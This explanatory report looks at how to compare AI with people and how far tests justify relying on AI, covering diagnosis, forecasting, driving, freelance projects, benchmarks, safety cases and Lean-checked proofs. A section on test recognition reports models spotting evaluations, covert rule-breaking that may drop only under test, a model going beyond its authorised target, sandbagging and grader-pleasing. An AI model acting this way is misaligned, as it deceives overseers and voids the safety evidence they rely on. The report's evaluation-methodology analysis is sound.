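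The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Those scores are equivalent to always giving the correct outcome a probability of about 72% and about 68%, respectively. By then, models had already overtaken the general public.

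The institute also found that the best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. It projected that the models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so the 2025 gap shouldn't guide a choice between people and models today.

The main weakness is that the superforecasters answered a single set of questions in the summer of 2024, while newer models have answered later ones. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but this is less convincing than having people and models answer the same questions on the same day. Some model entries also received the current market price for market questions. A model can do well on those questions by copying the price, which is a summary of human judgment.

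A ministry that wants one forecast could reasonably pick the forecaster with the lower Brier score, but if it is choosing a panel, it should also consider how much the members' errors overlap.

### Driving

Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers using crash records from real streets, but it is hard to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) makes this estimate for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025.

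The human benchmark comes from police reports of crashes in the same cities. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where Waymo's service didn't yet drive. For the less serious injury crashes, the human count includes an estimate of those that nobody reports to the police. The benchmark divides the crash count by the miles that people drove, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drove most.

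This last step can change the answer considerably. Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.5, but if driverless cars do three quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark for them is 3.5. A driverless fleet with a rate of 3 would look worse than people if compared with 2.5, but better if compared with 3.5.

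Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than the benchmark. Such crashes are rare, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99% fewer. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The counts included every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault. By June 2025 the cars had driven 96 million miles and, by the company's own count, had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury. These figures describe the fleet, software and cities of mid-2025, and other companies' cars may do better or worse.

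Waymo employs the study's researchers, although the crash reports they used are public. The benchmark also averages over all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and over old cars as well as new. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know whether driverless cars would make its streets safer, but a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional in a new car with automatic braking needs a stricter benchmark.

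Deaths are too rare to compare death rates reliably over these distances. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers. If the human rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles at that rate is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when m is about 3/λ. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. An average over past miles also leaves out the risk of a fault shared across the fleet, such as a bad software update.

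### Freelance projects

Paid projects take much longer than a diagnosis or a forecast and have no answer key. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. On average, a project took about 29 hours and cost $632. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, receives the same brief and files. Human raters then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

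In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on about 21%.

People are still ahead on this measure, but a client could already save money by trying the AI first and hiring a freelancer only when the result falls short. With a 41.3% success rate and a fee of $632, this saves an average of $261 in fees, so it is worthwhile if running the agent and checking its work cost less than that. In October 2025 the same calculation gave a saving of about $16, too little to cover checking the work. The calculation ignores delay and assumes that the client can recognise bad work, which is harder in architecture than in animation.

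The index overstates how well people perform because it includes only finished work that a professional delivered, not the freelancers who missed the deadline or misread the brief. But it also favours the AI by leaving out projects that need a conversation with the client. Anthropic itself reported the score for its model.

### AI research

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish its research tasks without human help. The estimates varied widely by task, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

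| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 25% estimate counts only tasks that agents finished alone. Some of the other 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in, though Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats them all as failures. Such interventions were common earlier in the year. In OpenAI's previous report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Rundown AI noted that the previous report's success charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This omission could make the success rates look better or worse than they were.

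The rise since March is harder to interpret than the gap between tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have learned what to delegate while the agents improved. A change in the mix can raise the total even if the agents don't improve. Suppose, for example, that agents always succeed at 60% of monitoring tasks and 15% of coding tasks. If researchers hand over 20 monitoring tasks and 80 coding tasks in March, the agents finish 24 of the 100. If they switch to 60 monitoring tasks and 40 coding tasks by October, the agents finish 42. Better models very probably account for part of OpenAI's real increase, but the totals can't show how much.

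The comparison with people is also indirect. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would take but didn't have people attempt them, so nobody knows how often a researcher would have failed. The figures also cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over. In the September report, agents still rarely did high-level planning. In November, the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

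Anthropic's figures use a different definition, so they can't go in the same table. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. This supports the view that agents do useful research, but the finding did not come from a controlled experiment and may not extend to research with vaguer goals.

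### Which features predict an AI lead

People who try to predict where AI will do well often look for fast feedback, checkable outcomes, digital information and short tasks. The first two help developers train a system and find its mistakes. Digital information gives the system access to what a person would see, and errors have less time to build up in a short task.

| Domain | Feedback | Checkable outcome | Digital information | Length | Ahead in the comparison |
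|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Immediate in the simulation | Yes | Yes, in the simulation | Short | AI, over lone generalists |
| Forecasting | Days to years | Yes | Mostly | Short | Superforecasters, in 2025 |
| Driving | Seconds | Yes | Only through sensors | Many short decisions | AI, in mid-2025 |
| Freelance projects | After a person reviews the work | Only by opinion | Yes | About 29 hours | People |
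| AI research | Varies with the task | Varies with the task | Yes | Hours | No direct comparison |

The pattern fits freelance work fairly well, since projects are long and only human opinion can settle whether the result is good. It also fits the fall in OpenAI's success rate from 46% to 35% as tasks get longer. Feedback could explain why AI had not overtaken human forecasters in 2025 on short questions with clear answers. Developers can shorten the wait for feedback by training a model on past events, but they must keep the answers out of any other text the model is given.

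Driving is an exception, because a street isn't digital information. Waymo had to turn it into data with cameras, radar and lasers, and its cars then did well in the cities it had prepared for. So when digital information is lacking, paying for sensors can sometimes supply it. That may not work for a doctor's examination, where it is less clear which sensors would capture what the doctor notices.

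MAI-DxO's lead in diagnosis was larger on the very hard cases (47 points) than on the emergency ones (33 points), so diagnosis doesn't fully fit the expectation that AI does best on routine cases either. Cases are often hard for a generalist because the disease is rare, which is less of a problem for a model trained on text about thousands of rare diseases. How hard a case is for people may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI.

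The code that runs OpenAI's models is the hardest exception to explain. It is entirely digital and engineers can test it, but agents finished only a quarter of the tasks involving it without help. Perhaps the tests miss what matters most, such as how the code behaves under heavy use, or perhaps each change depends on too many other parts of a large system. OpenAI's estimates don't show which explanation is right. A company deciding what to delegate would learn more from its own success rates for each kind of task than from the four features.

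The features also do not mark a fixed boundary. The best agent's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in the 13 months to November 2026, even though the projects were still as long and as hard to score. The features may be more useful for predicting which kinds of work AI will take longest to learn than which it will never do well.

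## What a test must show before an AI is relied on

A company that has measured its own success rates still has to decide what it can conclude from them. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 test scans and gets 950 right. A clinic would like to conclude that the AI will be right about 95% of the time on its own patients and can safely take over some of the reading. The test supports that conclusion only if it measures what the clinic cares about, any comparison with radiologists is fair, and the test scans resemble the clinic's. The AI's performance must also be steady enough that a good result isn't luck, and the AI must behave in use as it did under test.

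If the clinic were 90% sure of each of these five conditions, and they were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all five held. Testing on more scans helps with just one or two of the conditions.

### Measuring the right thing

Psychologists define test validity as how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so a score can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. Paul Meehl, who reviewed the early comparisons of clinicians and formulas, wrote one of the standard accounts of validity with Lee Cronbach in 1955.

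An AI model's overall score may not reflect how well it does a particular task. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at one point ranked first with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that on software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. Newer models have since overtaken both, but a company that used the overall index to choose an AI programmer at the time would have picked the weaker of the two.

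The same thing can happen when a company upgrades to a newer model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new model scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, because it more often left out key facts. A team that used the older model to explain its code to new staff should test the new one on that job before switching.

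A test score also depends on the scoring rule. One benchmark of professional documents has 1,275 criteria across 100 PDFs, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With about 13 criteria per document, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about a third of the documents. The share of documents passed is the relevant figure for a lawyer who must catch every exclusion in a contract, while the share of criteria met matters more to someone who wants a rough summary. Both figures are reliable only if the grader can't be misled, which is hard to ensure when the work is difficult to check.

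### Comparing fairly with people

The simplest fair comparison gives people and models the same questions. *CIVI* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for civic information, had people answer 150 of its 4,097 questions. The people got 92.7% right, and the best model on those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.3%. The models' scores on the 150 questions differed from their scores on the full set by only 1.8 points on average, so the smaller set was not unusually hard or easy for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer a leading model, so the gap is out of date, but other testers could copy the design.

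A fair comparison is much harder when past human decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. At an American bail hearing, the judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Court records later show whether the prediction was right, but only if the judge released the defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision selects which cases get a recorded outcome, or label.

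Suppose 100 defendants have identical written records. The judge releases the 50 who have relatives in the courtroom, and five of them miss their court date. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 20 would have missed it. An algorithm trained only on the records and the known outcomes will predict that 10% of such defendants miss court. If all 100 were released on that prediction, 25% would miss court.

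Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this with data from New York City. Some judges there release more people than others, and the courts assign cases to them almost at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. With made-up numbers, the method works like this:

1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court.
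2. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 14 of them miss court.
3. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the researchers pretend to jail the riskiest ten.
4. The researchers look up what those ten did. If six of them missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did.

The algorithm has now jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 12 missed court dates instead of 14. The courts recorded every outcome used in this calculation. But the method can only add people to the lenient judge's jail list, so it can't show what would have happened if the algorithm had released someone even the lenient judge jailed.

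To simulate a policy that decides every case afresh, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from released defendants with similar records, then check how much the results depended on those estimates. One simulation cut failures to appear in court, which the paper calls "crime", by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Another cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. Failure to appear is the risk that New York's judges were supposed to consider.

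Judges may also have aims that the algorithm's target leaves out, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant for one of those reasons hasn't made a prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes and found that, in their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that crime could be reduced while also reducing racial disparities. This is strong evidence that the court records held information the judges weren't using well, but weaker evidence about what would happen if judges received the algorithm's predictions as advice, because the simulations assume that the algorithm's ranking determines who is jailed.

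Selective labels are common elsewhere. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. A screening programme soon learns whether the women it calls back have cancer, but it may take years to learn of a cancer in a woman it sent home. If a clinic compares an AI with its radiologists only on patients the radiologists called back, the comparison will leave out the cancers that the radiologists missed and the AI would have caught.

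### Cases and settings like those in use

Even a fair comparison applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy and models sometimes fail, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. For each original question, at least one of five leading models had to fail at least once in four tries, and at least three of four people had to answer correctly. Scores on this benchmark therefore understate how often models succeed on ordinary easy questions.

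Scores also vary with the type of question. On the benchmark's strictest measure, which requires a model to be right every time, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 69.9% on visual ones. An office whose work is 90% mathematical or rule-following tasks and 10% visual ones could expect a score of about 95% on such questions, while an office with the opposite mix could expect about 73%. A test can account for this by scoring each type of case separately and weighting the scores by how often each type comes up in the actual job.

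A test result also depends on the system's settings. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score on the mathematical tasks dropped from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks barely changed. A company that tests a model at its highest reasoning setting and then runs it at a lower one to save money is relying on a system it hasn't tested.

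Test cases can also differ from real ones because the model has already seen them. Many benchmark developers keep some questions private for this reason, as Kelly and colleagues did with 432 of theirs. Artificial Analysis uses both public and private questions in its test of factual knowledge. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised that test's answers. However, keeping questions private doesn't make them any more like a particular clinic's or company's work.

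### Steady performance

Someone who uses an AI every day needs to know how often it will fail on a task it has done correctly before. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. They also grouped the questions in fours, each with an original and three variants that kept the logic but changed details such as names, order or layout.

If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

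C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but only 5/15, or 33%, on four. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting all 16 right for 92.4% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on single tries but 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right. Part of that gap came from refusals, which count as failures here. In a clinic, a refusal might do less harm than a wrong answer, because a person could step in.

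If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. A user can reduce the occasional errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Repetition won't help with questions the model always gets wrong, but a tester can find them in advance and send similar cases to a person.

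Finding similar cases is hard. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the others in the same family. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers, though reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. A tester who had tried only those three would have had little warning that most models would fail the fourth.

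The comparison doesn't show how consistent people are. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question once, but nobody asked the same person 16 times, so the 86% is a reason to check an AI's repeated work but not to prefer a person. On the questions that stayed in the benchmark, people were right 90.8% of the time on average, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores even though the selection favoured people. People and models also tended to struggle with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

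How much consistency matters depends on the job. If a mistake on one case doesn't affect the others, the single-try error rate is the right number for calculating expected loss. If an agent has to complete 16 steps and one mistake spoils the result, the chance of getting all of them right matters more.

### Knowing when not to answer

An AI that makes many mistakes may still be useful if it declines the cases it can't handle. Most tests ignore this by giving zero for both a wrong answer and a blank, so guessing can only help. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to distinguish wrong answers from blanks. It had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

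The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, to the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not its error rate across all questions. It answered more questions correctly than any other model on the test except Claude Fable 5.2.

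Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Readers can combine this with the other published figures to work out roughly what each model does with 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
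| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, although it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly. It gives about seven more wrong answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and leaves about 28 fewer questions for someone else. If a person takes over whenever the AI gives no full answer, Carbon is the better choice only when a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as passing a question on. A hospital pharmacist checking doses would probably consider a wrong answer far worse than that, while someone settling an argument about football may mind it less than having to pass the question on.

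The rates also cover different questions. Fable's covers the 21 in every 100 that it didn't answer correctly, and Argon's covers 52 in every 100, many of them presumably easier. The test measures factual recall, so a model that signals its limits there may not do so when it reads a scan.

### How many clean results are enough

A clinic may test an AI on 300 cases and find no errors at all. The true error rate could still be above zero, and there is a simple way to work out how far above. If each case has an independent chance p of an error, the chance of a clean run of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

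(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three (3/n). If the true rate were higher, 300 cases would produce no errors less than 5% of the time. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the clinic would need about 475 cases to reach 1%.

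The rule fails when errors aren't independent. If a shared fault spoils whole batches of decisions, 50 clean batches of 1,000 count as 50 trials of that fault, not 50,000, so the upper bound on the chance of a bad batch is 6%. An update to the AI also weakens the evidence, because the earlier cases tested a different system. The clinic can still count those cases only if it has some reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

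Tests for rare harms must be very large. At the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule requires driverless cars to travel 275 million miles without a death, the figure Kalra and Paddock calculated. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's much larger fleet had covered about a third of it by June 2025.

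Measuring the cars' death rate takes even longer than showing that it is no higher than people's. The 95% margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k of the count, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the test fleet. Kalra and Paddock estimated that some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles and concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe enough before people started using them.

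A short record without failures is weak evidence that an AI is safe. Paddock said that even 10 million miles of driving would not support statistical conclusions about safety, Automotive Fleet reported in *New testing methods urged for self driving cars*. A self-driving fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 90% chance of driving that far without a death.

Testers can get around the problem by counting less serious events that happen more often, such as crashes that injure someone. This works if the ratio of injury crashes to fatal crashes is about the same for software as for people, which is plausible but needs checking. A hospital could similarly count near misses.

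### When a model recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that the AI behaves the same way in the test as in use. A language model may behave differently if it can tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can do this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

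A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published later in 2025 by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The model's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it believed it was in a test and more if it did not. So some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. These models are several generations old, and there is little reason to expect more capable ones to be worse at spotting a test.

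Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, the testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. Running ten times as many cases will make that estimate more precise, but the rate in use will still be 5%. The rule of three gives a bound on the behaviour under test, and a larger sample doesn't make that bound apply to the behaviour in use.

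OpenAI's newer results are open to this doubt. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. A drop that large is probably a real improvement in the tested situation. But how far it carries over to other situations depends on how many cases the test included and whether GPT-6 Astra recognised them, which the zero result alone doesn't show.

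User reports can conflict with test scores. GPT-6.2 Astra was the steadiest model on Humanity's First Exam. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that most feedback on it was negative, that it often misjudged what users wanted, and that it seemed to aim for whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's opinion, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. But a buyer should look for this kind of gap between test and use.

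When a model can recognise a test, some conclusions from the results suffer much more than others. A model can't read a scan correctly just because it knows the scan is part of a test, so a high score is still good evidence of ability. A low score is less reliable evidence of inability, because the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, give the weakest evidence, because the model may only need to behave well while someone is looking. Testers can make their cases harder to recognise by copying them from real work. They can also compare test results with a sample of what the model does in ordinary use, although a model might recognise the monitoring too.

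### The safety case

No single test covers all of these conditions, so engineers in several dangerous industries write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Nuclear plants and railways use them too.

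A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. For breast screening, the claim might be that if the AI reports the clearly normal scans at this clinic, no more cancers will be missed per 10,000 women than two radiologists miss now. The case then states the context, including the software version, the X-ray machines and the patients. It breaks the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, such as that the test scans resemble the clinic's, that the missed cancers were counted fairly and that staff would notice a fault in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence supports it. The case also lists its assumptions and what would lead to the claim being withdrawn.

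This structure makes gaps easier to find. For example, someone might cite a trial in which the AI worked beside a radiologist as evidence that the AI is safe alone. Once they have to explain how the trial supports that claim, a reviewer can see that they need a further argument or another trial.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to advanced AI and distinguishes four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A control argument is that outside measures would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument relies on the judgment of credible AI advisers. An AI's ability to recognize tests particularly threatens trustworthiness arguments, because they depend on how the AI behaves when nobody is checking. Control arguments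 can avoid some of this problem, because evaluators can assume that the AI will misbehave and test whether the safeguards stop it.

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, and so look for evidence that it is. The engineer Nancy Leveson made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended looking for ways the system could be unsafe. The usual example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. One caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the hazard that probably caused the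 fire.

Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that an independent reviewer with the power to reject it might have found the hazard. But that makes the reviewer as important as the document. The reply also doesn't fully answer a second criticism, that nobody can be sure a list of hazards is complete. Engineers know a good deal about how aircraft fuel systems fail but have much less experience of how AI agents fail. A neat argument can also make the evidence look stronger than it is.

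Safety cases for AI also go out of date quickly. Someone who argued in October 2025 that AI agents could do little harm in freelance work, because they failed at nearly every project, would have needed a new argument by November 2026.

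## Relying on answers that people cannot check

A test score or a safety case depends on someone being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and this gets harder as AI improves. An expert can usually find the fault in a weak model's proof or program, but if the model is better at the task than the expert, the expert may approve a wrong answer because the mistakes are too subtle to notice.

Approval is evidence that an answer is right only if evaluators approve right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right with probability p, and its evaluators approve a share a of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. The probability that an approved answer is right is then

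pa / [pa + (1 − p)f]

If the AI is right 60% of the time, and evaluators approve 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then 82% of approved answers are right. If its wrong answers become more convincing and evaluators approve 60% of them, the figure drops to 69%. If they approve 90% of the wrong answers, it drops to 60%, the same as the AI's accuracy without any evaluation.

A very capable AI might be right 95% of the time and well worth relying on. But evaluators who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would approve just as many of its answers if it were right only half the time.

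### How hard an answer is to verify

Some answers are much easier to verify than to find. If an AI splits a huge number into two factors, anyone with a computer can multiply them to see whether the answer is right.

Other answers can be checked, but only with a lot of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Few organisations could get outside experts to check every answer they use.

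Sometimes nobody can verify an answer before acting on it. A government that asks an AI how a pension reform will affect people in 2050 has to decide on the reform long before then. A security team whose AI blocks attacks within seconds also cannot check the AI's decisions before they take effect.

Better tools can make answers easier to check. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language so that a computer can check every step, but this used to be very slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly spheres can pack together, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

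### A proof that nobody has read

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which is closely tied to how many primes there are up to a given size. The proof is 17 million lines of the formal language Lean. It came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Reading that many pages would take almost seven years at 100 pages a day.

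Every step of a Lean proof must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules. A program called the kernel checks only whether each step follows these rules, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A week earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained what such a check establishes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. He set out four questions to ask about any proof that an AI has written in Lean:

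1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can answer the last three almost entirely. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, reported the results a day after the release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved the library's own statement of the hypothesis. Lean's kernel has had a bug before, so volunteers also ran several other checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. One independent checker finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean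 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

The first question still needs human judgment. The library's statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains the exceptions. The function is zero at −2, so the statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers. In ordinary mathematics the function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. An early version of the statement left out the exception for 1, and would have been false if the assigned value had been zero, regardless of how the primes behave. The value isn't zero, so the omission was harmless, but it took people who understood both Lean and number theory to spot the risk.

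A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous than a false statement, because it can have a valid proof that passes every check. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard notes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

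The amount people must read varies widely. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is about 20 lines, which build on a library that experts have already vetted. For a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

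Checking the Lean version of a proof also doesn't check the written version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a flawed proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original equals 1. The model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

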